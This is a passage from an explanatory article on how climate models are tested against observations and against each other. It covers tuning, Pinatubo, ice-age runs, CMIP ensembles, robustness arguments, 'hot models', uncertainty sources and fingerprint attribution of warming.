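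The group chose the sensitivity to get that match, so the match is not evidence that 2.8°C is right. Mauritsen and Roeckner's other experiment is more informative because it shows that the timing of the warming is a stricter test than its size. Using a much simpler model, they kept the ECS at 7°C and strengthened the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 W/m². The total warming came out about right, but the simulated world was too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew quickly until the 1970s and then levelled off while greenhouse forcing kept rising, so the two errors cancelled over the whole record but not throughout it.

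### Telling a tuned match from a test

As with the old projections, the simplest check that a model was not tuned to the observations is whether they were made after the modellers finalised it. For older observations, readers have to rely on the modelling centre's account of what it tuned the model to. Centres often gave none, and the organisers of CMIP5 did not ask for one.

Parameter values can also reveal a problem. One American model, GFDL CM3, warmed too little over the 20th century because its aerosols had too strong an effect on clouds. Its developers later found that they could get realistic warming by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size, but that size was smaller than observations support. A very close match to observed warming is another warning sign. Internal variability alone can change a century's warming by about 0.1°C, so a good model would come closer than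 that only by chance.

The evidence of compensating errors across the whole set of models is weak. In 2007 Jeffrey Kiehl found that models with high sensitivity tended to have weaker total forcing, like Model B. Schmidt and colleagues put the correlation between sensitivity and aerosol forcing at only 0.24 in CMIP3 and 0.19 in CMIP5, too low to suggest that most groups were using one to offset the other.

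The years since 2014 are a fairly clean test of CMIP6, because its historical runs end there and nearly a third of all warming to date has happened since. Watson-Parris and colleagues scored 24 of the models on these years, using a scale where 0 matches the median model and 1 is perfect. Scores for global temperature ranged from –2.6 to +0.7. CanESM5 and UKESM1-0-LL were among the models that warmed too fast. A forecast of no further warming scored between –1.5 and –1.8. A simple energy balance model combined with a fixed map of warming scored +0.3 to +0.4, better than the typical full climate model. Simple models also did well among the old projections of global temperature.

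### The cooling after Pinatubo

When Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991, it put a haze of sulphate particles into the stratosphere and let modellers make a forecast they could check within two years. Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1992), in *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*, assumed a haze nearly twice as thick as the one from El Chichón in 1982. Their model predicted cooling from late 1991, the lowest temperatures late in 1992 and a return to record warmth later in the decade. *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news report in *Science*, put the predicted cooling at about half a degree and judged it correct from the temperatures for 1992. The model also predicted unusually cool summers in the middle of the continents, and Discover (1994) reported that these occurred in both 1992 and 1993, particularly in the American Midwest.

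A model could forecast the cooling correctly only because its errors cancelled out. Soden, Wetherald and colleagues therefore tested one feedback on its own in *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo* (2002). They ran a model with the observed haze, then ran it again without the heat-trapping effect of changes in water vapour.

| June 1991 to December 1995 | Average cooling |
|---|---|
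| Satellite observations | 0.30°C |
| Observations with El Niño removed | 0.33°C |
| Model with water-vapour feedback | 0.31°C |
| Model without it | 0.19°C |

The water vapour feedback increased the cooling by about 60%, close to the amplification models give for warming from doubled carbon dioxide. At the coldest point, total water vapour had fallen by about 3% in both the model and direct satellite measurements. Water vapour high in the atmosphere matters most for heat loss but is harder to measure, so Soden and colleagues compared the model with the raw satellite signal. If the upper air had not dried, the signal would have fallen by about 0.8°C, more than twice the observed drop.

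The Pinatubo experiment is one of the best tests of a feedback in climate science, but it tests only one feedback. The model's clouds were fixed in advance, so the experiment could not test the cloud feedback, which is the most uncertain. The cooling was also too brief to involve the deep ocean much. Every model developer now knows the Pinatubo record, so a new model that reproduces the cooling has passed an easier test than Hansen's did.

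### The pattern projected in 1989

In 1989 Ronald Stouffer, Syukuro Manabe and Kirk Bryan published a map of the warming that an early coupled model produced as carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. In the model, land warmed faster than ocean, the Arctic warmed most, and the Southern Ocean warmed very little because its surface water mixes deeply with the cold water below. In *Assessing temperature pattern projections made in 1989* (2017), Stouffer and Manabe compared the projection with the observed change between 1961–1990 and 1991–2015. The large-scale patterns were similar, and The Independent reported that the two had not expected the projection to be so accurate.

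Nobody could have tuned the 1989 model to a pattern that had hardly begun to appear. A lucky choice of forcing can't easily explain the match either, since too much or too little forcing would mostly change the amount of warming everywhere and leave the contrast between land and sea in place. But these are the broadest features of the map, and simple physics accounts for most of them. As a minimum, Watson-Parris and colleagues now require a model to warm land roughly 1.2 to 1.6 times as much as the ocean, and the Arctic at least 1.5 times as much as the globe. A match at this scale is little help to someone who wants to know how rainfall will change in Kenya.

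### The last ice age

Modellers use past climates to test models under conditions far outside the range of modern measurements. To simulate the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, they add the ice sheets, lower the sea level, cut carbon dioxide to about 190 parts per million and let the simulated climate settle. They then compare the result with temperatures that other researchers have inferred from pollen and the remains of sea creatures. The world was then about 5°C to 7°C colder than today.

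CESM2, a prominent American model with an ECS of about 5.2°C, failed this test badly. Jiang Zhu and colleagues reported in 2021 that its simulated ice age was more than 11°C colder. Later work traced the model's high sensitivity to flaws in its formulas for cloud droplets and ice. Yet according to Watson-Parris and colleagues, CESM2 is one of the two best CMIP6 models at reproducing the geographical pattern of the climate since 2015. A realistic present-day climate is evidently a poor guide to whether a model responds correctly to a large change.

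The ice-age test is more useful for identifying models that are much too sensitive than for comparing the rest. Estimates of ice-age temperature span 2°C, and feedbacks in a cold world with ice sheets over Canada and Scandinavia may differ from those in a warmer one.

### Ocean, ice and upper air

A model that disagrees with an observation is not necessarily wrong. The IPCC's *Testing Models Against Past and Present Climate* (2007) advises modellers to disregard a difference that is within internal variability, the expected differences in forcing or the uncertainty of the observations. Several mismatches are too large or persistent to dismiss on these grounds.

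The most important mismatch between models and observations is in the ocean. From 1979 to 2020 the eastern tropical Pacific and much of the Southern Ocean cooled slightly, while models generally simulated warming in both. Robert Wills and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Climate Model Biases in the Large-Scale Patterns of Recent Sea-Surface Temperature and Sea-Level Pressure Change*, compared the observed trends with large sets of runs from 16 models. They put the probability of such differences arising from the climate's internal variability at less than 5%, but this assumes that the models simulate slow natural swings correctly, which is in doubt.

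One explanation for the mismatch in the Pacific is that the models' equatorial water starts out too cold, which makes it warm too readily. In the Southern Ocean, a likely factor is that most models leave out meltwater from Antarctica, which floats because it is fresh and keeps warmer water from reaching the surface. Faulty observations are a weak explanation for the period since 1979, when satellites were available, but they are a real problem for Pacific trends over the whole 20th century.

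Models have also failed to match the observed trend in Antarctic sea ice. The IPCC's fifth assessment reported that the ice's extent grew by 1.2% to 1.8% a decade from 1979 to 2012, while most models simulated a slight decline. Ian Eisenman and colleagues argued in 2014 that a change in how researchers processed the satellite data had exaggerated the growth. Others proposed winds, meltwater or natural variability as causes. The ice declined sharply from 2016, and its winter maximum in 2023 was about 1 million square kilometres below the previous record low. The long-term trend is now closer to the models', but this is a limited success because they did not simulate decades of slow growth followed by a sharp decline.

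Critics of the models most often cite the warming of the air several kilometres above the tropics. This air should warm faster than the surface because rising moist air releases heat as its vapour condenses, but this extra warming has been smaller than the models projected. AR6 found that most models overestimated the warming of the upper tropical troposphere by at least 0.1°C a decade between 1979 and 2014.

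Po-Chedley and colleagues (2022), in *Internal variability and forcing influence model–satellite differences*, tried to separate the causes of the gap between models and satellite measurements. They estimated that human and other outside influences had warmed the middle troposphere by 0.25°C a decade and that natural fluctuations had offset 0.07 ± 0.07°C of this. In one model, an inconsistency in the data on smoke from fires had added a further 0.04°C. Satellite measurements are uncertain too, and RealClimate plots results from several teams that process much the same microwave readings in different ways.

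The ocean and upper-air errors are partly the same error. Models given observed sea temperatures come closer to the satellite measurements, so a good part of the excess upper-air warming comes from the wrong pattern of surface temperatures. The two errors are therefore not independent failures, and the upper-air gap does not directly measure how far the models overestimate sensitivity. Excess sensitivity probably explains some of the gap, though, since the hottest CMIP6 models also warm too fast at the surface.

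### Regional rainfall

Climate models simulate rainfall less well than the other things people most want to know about. Many models produce two bands of heavy rain in the tropical Pacific, one on each side of the equator, where the real ocean has mainly one. Some put too little rain over monsoon regions and others too much. Hourdin and colleagues say these errors often persist despite tuning, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, models tuned for more realistic week-to-week variations in tropical rain often end up with a less realistic average climate. Models also tend to start thunderstorms over land several hours too early in the day. Errors that remain after every adjustment suggest structural uncertainty, meaning that the formulas are inadequate and better parameter values alone will not fix them.

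Past climates show that models can also underestimate changes in rainfall. About 6,000 years ago, a shift in the Earth's orbit strengthened summer sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere, the West African monsoon moved north, and much of the Sahara was green. Successive generations of models have simulated too little rain there for that period. Watson-Parris and colleagues set a modest threshold for models to pass, an extra 0.5 mm of rain a day over North Africa in summer.

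Most models projected that East Africa would become wetter, but its March-to-May rains declined from the 1980s to around 2010. Natural swings in the Pacific and Indian Oceans may explain the decline, in which case the projection could still prove right. But the same models get the Pacific trend wrong, so the projection deserves less trust than their agreement suggests.

The available observations also limit these tests. Rain gauges are sparse in much of the tropics, and rainfall varies so much from year to year that global totals since 2015 are of little use for telling a good model from a bad one.

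### The record heat from 2023 on

The heat of 2023 surprised many climate scientists. Helge Goessling and colleagues (2025), in *Recent global temperature surge intensified by record-low planetary albedo*, found that long-term warming, El Niño and other known influences did not account for about 0.2°C of that year's warmth. They attributed most of this 0.2°C to the Earth reflecting a record-low share of sunlight, mainly because there was less low cloud over the northern mid-latitudes and the tropics. They could not determine how much of the cloud loss came from cleaner air, natural variability or a feedback to warming.

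Jens Terhaar and colleagues (2025), in *Record sea surface temperature jump in 2023–2024 unlikely but not unexpected*, tested whether climate models can produce a jump like the one in the title. From April 2023 to March 2024, the sea surface was on average 0.25°C warmer than in the previous record period. They estimated that a jump this large happens about once in 512 years at the current rate of warming and would be practically impossible without that warming. Similar jumps occurred among their 270 model runs, after which temperatures fell back towards the long-term trend.

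The main dispute is over the effect of cleaner ship fuel. New rules cut the fuel's sulphur content in 2020, which reduced the particles that brighten clouds. Most estimates of the resulting forcing are around 0.1 to 0.2 W/m², while Hansen's group argued in 2025 for about 0.5. The standard CMIP6 runs leave out both this change and the water vapour that the Hunga Tonga volcano put into the stratosphere in 2022, so some of the mismatch between these runs and recent observations may come from missing forcing rather than model error.

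On this evidence the temperature spike alone is a weak argument against the models, but the energy budget is a bigger worry. Watson-Parris and colleagues found that every CMIP6 model they scored underestimated the rise in the Earth's energy imbalance between 2015 and 2024 by about half. Internal variability would not normally make all the models err in the same direction by that much unless they share a fault in how they simulate it. Missing forcing probably explains some of the shortfall. If the rest comes from clouds thinning in response to warming, future warming will be greater than most of these models project.

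### Machine-learned models

Some newer climate models learn part or all of their behaviour from data instead of physical equations. Those that imitate a conventional model can reproduce its regional temperature and rainfall under new scenarios very well, but they also copy its errors. Those trained on observations can easily do well on present-day statistics by picking up correlations that may not hold in a warmer world, and they may match the Pinatubo cooling because it was in their training data. Watson-Parris and colleagues propose a harder test, in which a machine-learned model trains only on a conventional model's simulation of the past and then has to predict that model's future. They provide three conventional models, with ECS values of about 2.3°C, 3.6°C and 5.2°C, because a machine-learned model is unlikely to predict all three correctly by luck. Their example scorecard covers only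 conventional models, so it doesn't show whether any machine-learned model can pass.

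## Comparing models with one another

Researchers can't yet compare a projection for 2100 with observations, so they also check whether different models produce the same result. The comparison is fair because modelling centres run the same experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP).

CMIP's organisers specify a set of runs and supply the inputs. Each modelling centre first holds carbon dioxide and the other forcings at pre-industrial levels for several centuries. This control run shows how much the model's climate fluctuates or drifts by itself. Two further runs, with added carbon dioxide, give the model's ECS and TCR. The centre also simulates the years since 1850 with the forcings that occurred, then continues into the future under shared scenarios. It puts the output into a public archive in a standard format.

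Since the models receive much the same inputs, most differences in their results come from internal variability or from the way each model works. Taylor and colleagues (2012), who set out the plans for CMIP5, wanted to find out why models given similar inputs respond so differently.

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) grew out of comparisons of atmosphere models in the late 1980s, and its third phase, CMIP3, was the first to open its output to all researchers. The collection of models, or ensemble, contains whatever was contributed by centres with the resources and interest to take part, as Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*. Nobody selects the models for quality or variety.

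### The argument from agreement

Many climate scientists have more confidence in a result when nearly all the models produce it. Their reasoning, known as the robustness argument, goes roughly like this:

1. Models with different assumptions about clouds, ocean mixing and other uncertain processes all give the same result.
2. The models are independent, so a mistake in one is unlikely to be in the others.
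3. If the result came from one mistaken assumption, models without that assumption would probably give a different result.
4. The result therefore probably does not depend on any one assumption.

This conclusion is only about models. Extending it to the real climate requires assuming that what the models have in common is close enough to the truth. For example, all their grids are too coarse to represent individual clouds, and most of the models leave out meltwater from Antarctica. The assumption failed in the eastern tropical Pacific, which cooled slightly while the models generally simulated warming there.

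### Shared code

Researchers have tested whether climate models are independent by comparing their output. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, compared the patterns of temperature and rainfall in control runs and grouped the most similar models together. Successive versions of a model strongly resembled each other, as did models from the same institution and models that used versions of the same atmosphere component. Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman extended the analysis to CMIP5 in 2013, and Abramowitz and colleagues report that models with shared components again produced similar output. In 2018 Julien Boé counted the components that CMIP5 models shared and found that sharing even one identical component, whether atmosphere, ocean, land or sea ice, made two models' results measurably closer.

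Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, used published descriptions to reconstruct the code ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP3, CMIP5 or CMIP6. They sorted the models into 14 families. The three largest families supplied about half the model runs in CMIP3 and about 70% in CMIP6.

The size of a model family depends a good deal on who can get the code. The largest family descends from an American model with public source code, and the next largest from a European weather forecasting model that is widely licensed in Europe. CESM2, which simulated a far too cold last ice age, belongs to the American family. Its relatives in CMIP6 come from China, Italy, Norway, South Korea and Taiwan, so when these models agree, it may be partly because they share code.

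Models can share some components without weakening the argument. Every model should use the same laws of fluid motion, because observations support them. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that independence matters where observations do not settle how to represent a process, as with clouds. Two models may give similar output because both are close to the real climate. But two groups that share no code may still make the same mistake, because they read the same papers and test their models against the same data. For these reasons, there is no agreed measure of how independent two models are.

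### Thirty models that count as three

A simple calculation shows how much dependence can matter. Suppose there are N models, each with a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance (the square of the typical error) of their average is then:

σ² × (1 + (N – 1)ρ) / N

With independent models, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/N. The number of independent models that would give an equally accurate average is therefore:

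effective number = N / (1 + (N – 1)ρ)

For 30 models with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of models is 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.3), or about 3.1. Ten models count as 2.7 and a hundred as 3.3. Adding more models of the same kind hardly raises the effective number, which can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

If each model's projection is typically wrong by 0.5°C, the average of 30 models with independent errors would typically be wrong by about 0.09°C. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.3, the average would typically be wrong by about 0.28°C. Nearly all of that error is shared by every model, so it does not show up as disagreement between them. Someone who judged the accuracy of the average from the spread of the models would be much too confident.

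The correlation of 0.3 is only an example. Pennell and Reichler estimated in 2011 that the 24 CMIP3 models they studied were equivalent to about eight independent ones, based on how similar their errors were. They used a different method, but their result would correspond to a correlation of about 0.09 in this formula. The right figure also depends on the question, because two models may share a cloud scheme but have different ocean components.

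### Three philosophers on agreement

The philosopher Wendy Parker examined the robustness argument in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). One way to justify the argument would be to show that the ensemble almost certainly includes at least one model that is adequate for the question, since an answer that all the models agreed on would then be correct. But nobody has systematically sampled the plausible models or knows how wide their range is.

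Parker also considered Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes. If 31 jurors each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 87% of the time. If they all copy one juror, the figure stays at 60%. Climate models fall between these two cases, and nobody can show that each has a better than even chance of being right about an untested question. Parker called the findings "disappointing". Agreement among today's models does not by itself show that a projection is likely to be true, though there may be other good reasons to believe it.

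In *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, Elisabeth Lloyd (2015) defends a different kind of robustness. The models she discusses share a causal core, the absorption and emission of heat by greenhouse gases, but differ in their other assumptions. Separate observations and experiments support many of these assumptions. In one of her examples, 58 simulations by 14 models all reproduced warming in the late 20th century. Lloyd argues that this success, combined with the independent support for the models' parts, gives good reason to accept the causal core they share.

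Lloyd's argument is mainly about what caused past warming, while Parker's is about whether agreement between models makes a projection more likely to be true, so both can be right. Explaining an outcome is different from predicting it. For example, Lloyd notes that exposure to the measles virus explains every case of the disease but is a poor predictor of which exposed people will fall ill.

In *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science* (2018), Eric Winsberg tries to cover both questions with one rule, that a further line of evidence adds support when it rules out a plausible alternative explanation of the earlier evidence. If several models put ECS above 2°C, the cause might be a shared flaw in how they represent clouds. A similar estimate from past temperatures would be hard to explain that way, because the measurements do not depend on how models represent clouds. According to Greg Lusk's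 review of *Philosophy and Climate Science*, Winsberg concludes in that book that Parker is mostly right about models alone and Lloyd is right about models combined with other evidence.

Winsberg also thinks a second model can sometimes rule out another explanation for a result. If the result might be due to a coarse grid, a modeller can halve the size of the grid boxes and see whether the result changes. If it might be due to the cloud formula, the modeller can try another. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, objects to the cloud example because the two formulas contradict each other. If the choice of formula matters, at most one of the models can be right for good reasons, so the soundness of both cannot explain why they agree. If the choice does not matter, the second model was bound to agree, and nobody learns anything from the agreement. Harris argues that a modeller who does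 not know whether the choice matters faces the same problem.

That last step seems hasty. A modeller who suspects that the result depends on the cloud formula learns something if changing the formula leaves the result the same. Harris also criticises only one explanation of why agreement counts as evidence, and does not deny that it can count. In one of Harris's examples, at most one person in a room saw a murder, yet everyone independently names the same suspect. The investigator should become more confident that the suspect is guilty, even though most of those people must be guessing or lying.

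Agreement among models is most useful when other evidence also supports the result. Models agree that land warms faster than ocean, and simple physics and measurements support this too. They also agree that East Africa will become wetter, but this result has much less support from other evidence.

### Why the spread is not a probability

The share of models in an ensemble that give a result is not the probability that the result is correct. About 18% of CMIP6 models have an equilibrium climate sensitivity above 5°C, but the IPCC's very likely range in AR6, which also draws on evidence from outside these models, ends at 5°C and leaves a roughly 5% chance of a higher value.

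CMIP does not draw its models at random, and nobody can list all the possible models, so the collection cannot represent them the way a random poll represents public opinion. If every model counts equally, a family of related models has more influence the more members it has. Some centres also submit several versions of one model, and counting each version separately can make the range of results too narrow or shift its centre.

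The models differ in their equations as well as their parameter values, so comparing them gives some idea of structural uncertainty. But the comparison covers only structures that somebody has built, so a process that every group leaves out adds nothing to the spread, however much it matters. The real world can also fall outside the range, as it did when the Earth's energy imbalance rose faster than in any of the CMIP6 models that Watson-Parris and colleagues scored.

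Scientists can still use an ensemble to help form a probability. Parker's *Whose Probabilities?* (2010) takes a middle position, with conditions that include "ownership" and "justification". Scientists should be prepared to state the probability as their own view and to give reasons for it beyond a count of models.

Giving models unequal weights can improve on counting every model equally, but it can also make the results worse. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which choosing models only for their performance, without regard to shared ancestry, sometimes gave a worse average than choosing them at random. One possible reason is that several of the best performers are near-copies with the same faults.

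### The models that ran too hot

Many CMIP6 models were unusually sensitive. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), by Zeke Hausfather and other climate scientists, 27% of CMIP6 models had a higher ECS than any CMIP5 model. The average ECS rose from 3.3°C in CMIP5 to 3.8°C in CMIP6. Stronger cloud feedbacks were a large part of the reason.

Several studies found that the most sensitive models reproduced past warming poorly, and those tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly. These results cast doubt on the higher estimate of sensitivity, although the new models were better in many other ways. A major review by Sherwood and colleagues in 2020 had also used several kinds of evidence to narrow the range of likely sensitivity.

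Shared code probably exaggerated the rise in average equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) from CMIP5 to CMIP6. When Kuma and colleagues divided the weight among branches of the models' family tree instead of weighting every run equally, the difference in average ECS between the two phases fell from 0.47°C to 0.06°C. This suggests that highly sensitive branches were overrepresented in CMIP6. It does not fully explain the change, because the same weighting widened the gap between the phases in the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide.

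Earlier IPCC reports had mostly used the average and spread of the models, an approach that researchers call model democracy. For global temperature, AR6's authors replaced it with a procedure in several steps:

1. They took three published studies that had used observed warming to constrain the CMIP6 projections, so that models that had warmed at an unrealistic rate had less influence.
2. They averaged the three resulting ranges for each scenario.
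3. They ran an emulator, a very simple climate model that can imitate more complex ones, with the sensitivity range that AR6 had assessed separately.
4. They combined the emulator's range with the average from the three studies.

Weighting models differently can change their average projection. Suppose five models project 2.0°C, 2.2°C, 2.4°C, 3.4°C and 3.5°C of warming, for a plain average of 2.7°C. If the last two are near-copies and count as one model, the average falls to 2.5°C. If that combined model also simulated past warming as faster than it was, and so gets half the weight of each of the others, the average falls to 2.4°C.

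AR6's assessed warming for 2100 was 0.2°C to 0.7°C lower than the plain CMIP6 average, depending on the scenario. Relative to 2015–2020, that is 15% to 29% less warming.

The constraint depends on the past being a good guide to how the climate will respond. If the eastern Pacific starts to warm as the models project, global warming could be faster than the record of recent decades implies. The hot models would then look somewhat less wrong, but their simulations of the ice age would still be poor.

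### What went wrong for users

The IPCC published the data and instructions needed to reproduce its assessed temperatures, but for impact studies it provided only global temperature and sea level. Researchers studying crops in India or the hottest day of the year in Spain still needed output from individual models. Many took a plain average of the models, as they had with CMIP5, and so included the excess warming that AR6 had removed.

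This exaggerated the effects that depend most on temperature, such as heatwaves, the loss of Arctic sea ice and water shortages. In *Too Hot To Be True*, a presentation to researchers who model climate impacts, Lange (2022) warned that impacts appeared earlier and were larger by 2100 in simulations based on CMIP6 than in those based on CMIP5. Readers could easily mistake this difference for a discovery about crops or rivers when part of it came from the choice of climate models. Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* describes a study that projected a mass extinction in the ocean under a high-emissions scenario with about 18°C of warming by 2300.

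In their Carbon Brief article, Hausfather and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, keeping only the models whose TCR is within AR6's likely range of 1.4°C to 2.2°C. This discards about 40% of the models and gives warming close to AR6's assessment. Screening by ECS works about as well but discards 60%.

The disadvantage of removing models that are too sensitive to greenhouse gases is that it discards information those models can still provide about other things. Projections of drought in the American Southwest, for instance, differ widely for reasons that have little to do with sensitivity.

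The other remedy is to compare models at the same amount of global warming instead of in the same year. If one model reaches 2°C in 2040 and another in 2060, a researcher takes the years around 2040 from the first and around 2060 from the second, then compares their heatwaves or rainfall. This method keeps all the models and removes most of the effect of their different sensitivities. To estimate when a city should expect those conditions, the researcher needs a separate estimate of when the world will reach 2°C. Some climate effects also depend on how quickly the warming happens or where the aerosols are.

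The hot models are still useful for studying unlikely but very damaging outcomes. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) argues that they help answer "what if" questions about very high sensitivity. A planner designing a flood barrier may well want to know how it would perform in such a future, provided nobody presents that future as the expected one.

### Where the uncertainty in a projection comes from

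Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton showed in 2009 how to divide the uncertainty in a projection among three sources. They fitted a smooth curve to the temperatures in each model run. The fluctuations around the curves measure internal variability, the differences between models under one scenario measure model uncertainty, and the differences between the scenarios' averages measure scenario uncertainty. If the three are independent, their variances add up to the total:

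total variance = scenario variance + model variance + internal variance

The table shows a rough version of this division, calculated from the global temperatures in AR6's Summary for Policymakers. The scenario figure is the standard deviation of the best estimates for the five main scenarios, which run from 1.5°C to 1.6°C for 2021–2040 and from 1.4°C to 4.4°C for 2081–2100. The model figure is the width of the very likely (90%) range for SSP2-4.5 divided by 3.29, which gives the standard deviation of a bell curve. That range is 1.2°C to 1.8°C in the first period and 2.1°C to 3.5°C in the second. The figure for internal variability is an assumed standard deviation of 0.1°C. Each source's share is its squared standard deviation divided by the sum of all three squares.

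| Source | 2021–2040 | Share | 2081–2100 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.04°C | 4% | 1.11°C | 86% |
| Model | 0.18°C | 74% | 0.43°C | 13% |
| Internal variability | 0.10°C | 23% | 0.10°C | 1% |

Model uncertainty more than doubles between the two periods, but its share of the total falls because the scenarios diverge so much. The near-term shares are sensitive to the assumed internal variability of 0.1°C, which may be too high for a 20-year average. If it were 0.05°C, the share from internal variability would be 7% and the share from models 89%.

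Hawkins and Sutton found that internal variability matters more over smaller areas and shorter periods. For a single region, they found that internal variability and model uncertainty are the main sources of uncertainty for the first decade or two. Better models could not remove most of this variability, so a farmer asking about rainfall in the 2030s may never get a precise answer.

The share of projection uncertainty attributed to emissions scenarios depends on which scenarios the researchers include, and adding a more extreme one would increase it. This share does not measure how likely any level of emissions is. When the shares are calculated directly from an ensemble of models, the share attributed to the models leaves out errors common to all of them.

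### CMIP7 in 2026

The next phase, CMIP7, is under way and includes an Assessment Fast Track, a limited set of experiments that centres are meant to run early enough for the IPCC's seventh assessment. At a United Nations meeting in Bonn in June 2026, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said these experiments would cover a narrower range of emissions than CMIP6. According to the Pacific news service PINA, he said the highest emissions were no longer plausible, partly because of progress in clean energy. Critics had argued for years that they were never plausible. Skea also said many of the lower paths no longer fitted recent trends, because global emissions had not fallen.

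Skea warned that the range of projected warming might not narrow as much, because the climate's response remains uncertain. According to the figures in the table, leaving out SSP5-8.5 reduces the scenario share for 2081–2100 from 86% to 79%, but the model uncertainty is still 0.43°C.

In June, governments had not yet agreed when the three main reports of the seventh assessment would come out, and Skea hoped for a decision in October. Early deadlines would leave modelling centres less time to finish their CMIP7 runs, and other researchers less time to check for another group of hot models.

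## Working out how much of the warming people caused

Climate scientists also use models to work out why the world has warmed. Detection means showing that a change is too large to be internal variability, and attribution means estimating how much of it each cause produced.

Researchers use climate models to simulate the 20th century without human influence, since they can't observe it. CMIP6 included sets of runs in which only one cause changed over time: greenhouse gases, aerosols, or the Sun and volcanoes together. The pattern of warming or cooling that each cause produces is called its fingerprint. Greenhouse gases warm nearly the whole world at a growing rate. Aerosols cool it, most strongly over land and between about 1950 and 1980, while a large volcanic eruption cools it for a year or two.

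### Fitting the fingerprints to the record

Researchers then look for the mixture of fingerprints that best matches the observations, using a regression:

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₃ + ε

Researchers estimate how much each cause contributed with the equation Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₃ + ε. Y is the observed temperature in each region and period. X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the fingerprints, which are the simulated responses to greenhouse gases, aerosols and natural causes. Each β is the scaling factor by which researchers must multiply a fingerprint to match the record. The remainder, ε, should be internal variability.

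Li and Li (2026) describe a typical set-up in *Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution*. For the global analysis, they divided the world into 54 large boxes and the years from 1951 to 2020 into five-year averages, which gave 696 observed values. They averaged about 40 runs for each fingerprint, which cancelled out most of the internal variability. To measure that variability, they cut control runs, in which no outside influence changes, into 181 segments of 70 years. The regression gives less weight to patterns that fluctuate a lot in those segments, which is why researchers call the method optimal fingerprinting.

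A scaling factor of one means the models simulated a response of the right size, and zero means the response does not appear in the observations. At 0.8, the real response is 20% smaller than the simulated one. Researchers say they have detected a cause if the factor's whole confidence interval is above zero. If the interval also includes one, the simulated size is consistent with the observations, and researchers attribute part of the change to that cause.

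The table shows an invented example with one fingerprint and four periods, in °C.

| Period | Simulated human warming | Observed warming | Simulated × 1.13 | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.11 | +0.09 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.23 | –0.13 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.56 | +0.04 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The best scaling factor is the sum of simulated times observed warming, divided by the sum of the squares of the simulated warming:

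β = 1.06 / 0.94 = 1.13

If the control runs typically fluctuate by 0.1°C from period to period, independently each time, the 90% interval is 1.13 ± 1.645 × 0.1 / √0.94, or 0.96 to 1.30, which excludes zero and includes one. The human-caused warming in the last period is 1.13 × 0.8, or 0.90°C, with a range of 0.77°C to 1.04°C.

The last step is to check the residuals, which are the temperature changes the regression doesn't explain. Their typical size here is about 0.09°C, close to the 0.1°C typical of fluctuations in the control runs. Much larger residuals would suggest that the models fluctuate too little or that the regression leaves out a cause of the temperature changes. *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting* (Allen and Tett, 1999) introduced a formal version of this check, the residual consistency test.

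The regression adjusts the size of each response, so a model that is too sensitive does not necessarily lead to an overestimate of human-caused warming. The method depends more on the model getting the timing and geography of the response right.

### From three studies to one estimate

In *Constraining human contributions to observed warming since the pre-industrial period*, Gillett, Kirchmeier-Young and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of regression to 13 CMIP6 models. They estimated that people had warmed the world by 1.11°C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a 90% range of 0.92°C to 1.30°C. The observed warming was 1.06°C, so human influence can account for all of it. Given the range, natural causes could also have added or removed about a tenth of a degree.

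AR6's chapter on attribution, *Human Influence on the Climate System* (Eyring, Gillett and colleagues, 2021), combined this result with two others. Karsten Haustein and colleagues had fitted a very simple climate model to the temperature record, and Ribes, Qasmi and Gillett had used observations to narrow the range of CMIP6 results.

| Estimate for 2010–2019 | Human-caused warming | Range |
|---|---|---|
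| Haustein and colleagues | 1.06°C | 0.94–1.22°C |
| Gillett and colleagues | 1.11°C | 0.92–1.30°C |
| Ribes and colleagues | 1.03°C | 0.89–1.17°C |
| AR6 | 1.07°C | 0.8–1.3°C |

AR6's best estimate is the average of the three studies' estimates. Its range is the narrowest that covers all three of their ranges, with its limits given to the nearest 0.1°C. Each study gave a 90% range, but Eyring and colleagues called the combined range only "likely", which in IPCC usage means a probability of at least 66%, because the studies might share faults, such as errors in the forcing that all the models used. They put the contribution of the Sun and volcanoes between –0.1°C and +0.1°C, and that of internal variability between –0.2°C and +0.2°C.

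A group that includes many AR6 authors updates these figures every year using much the same methods. The latest update, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), puts human-caused warming at 1.24°C for 2016–2025, with a likely range of 1.0°C to 1.5°C. For 2025 alone, the estimate is 1.37°C, with a range of 1.1°C to 1.7°C. The observed temperature that year was 1.39°C above the 1850–1900 average, close to what human influence alone would produce. In 2024, the observed temperature was 0.15°C above the human-caused level, mostly because of natural fluctuations.

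The rate of warming is harder to estimate than the total. The 2026 update gives 0.27°C a decade for human-caused warming, with a range of 0.2°C to 0.4°C. The regression method gives a higher rate than the other two because, according to the update, there are too few model runs to average out all the internal variability, and some of it ends up in the human fingerprint.

### Evidence that needs no complex model

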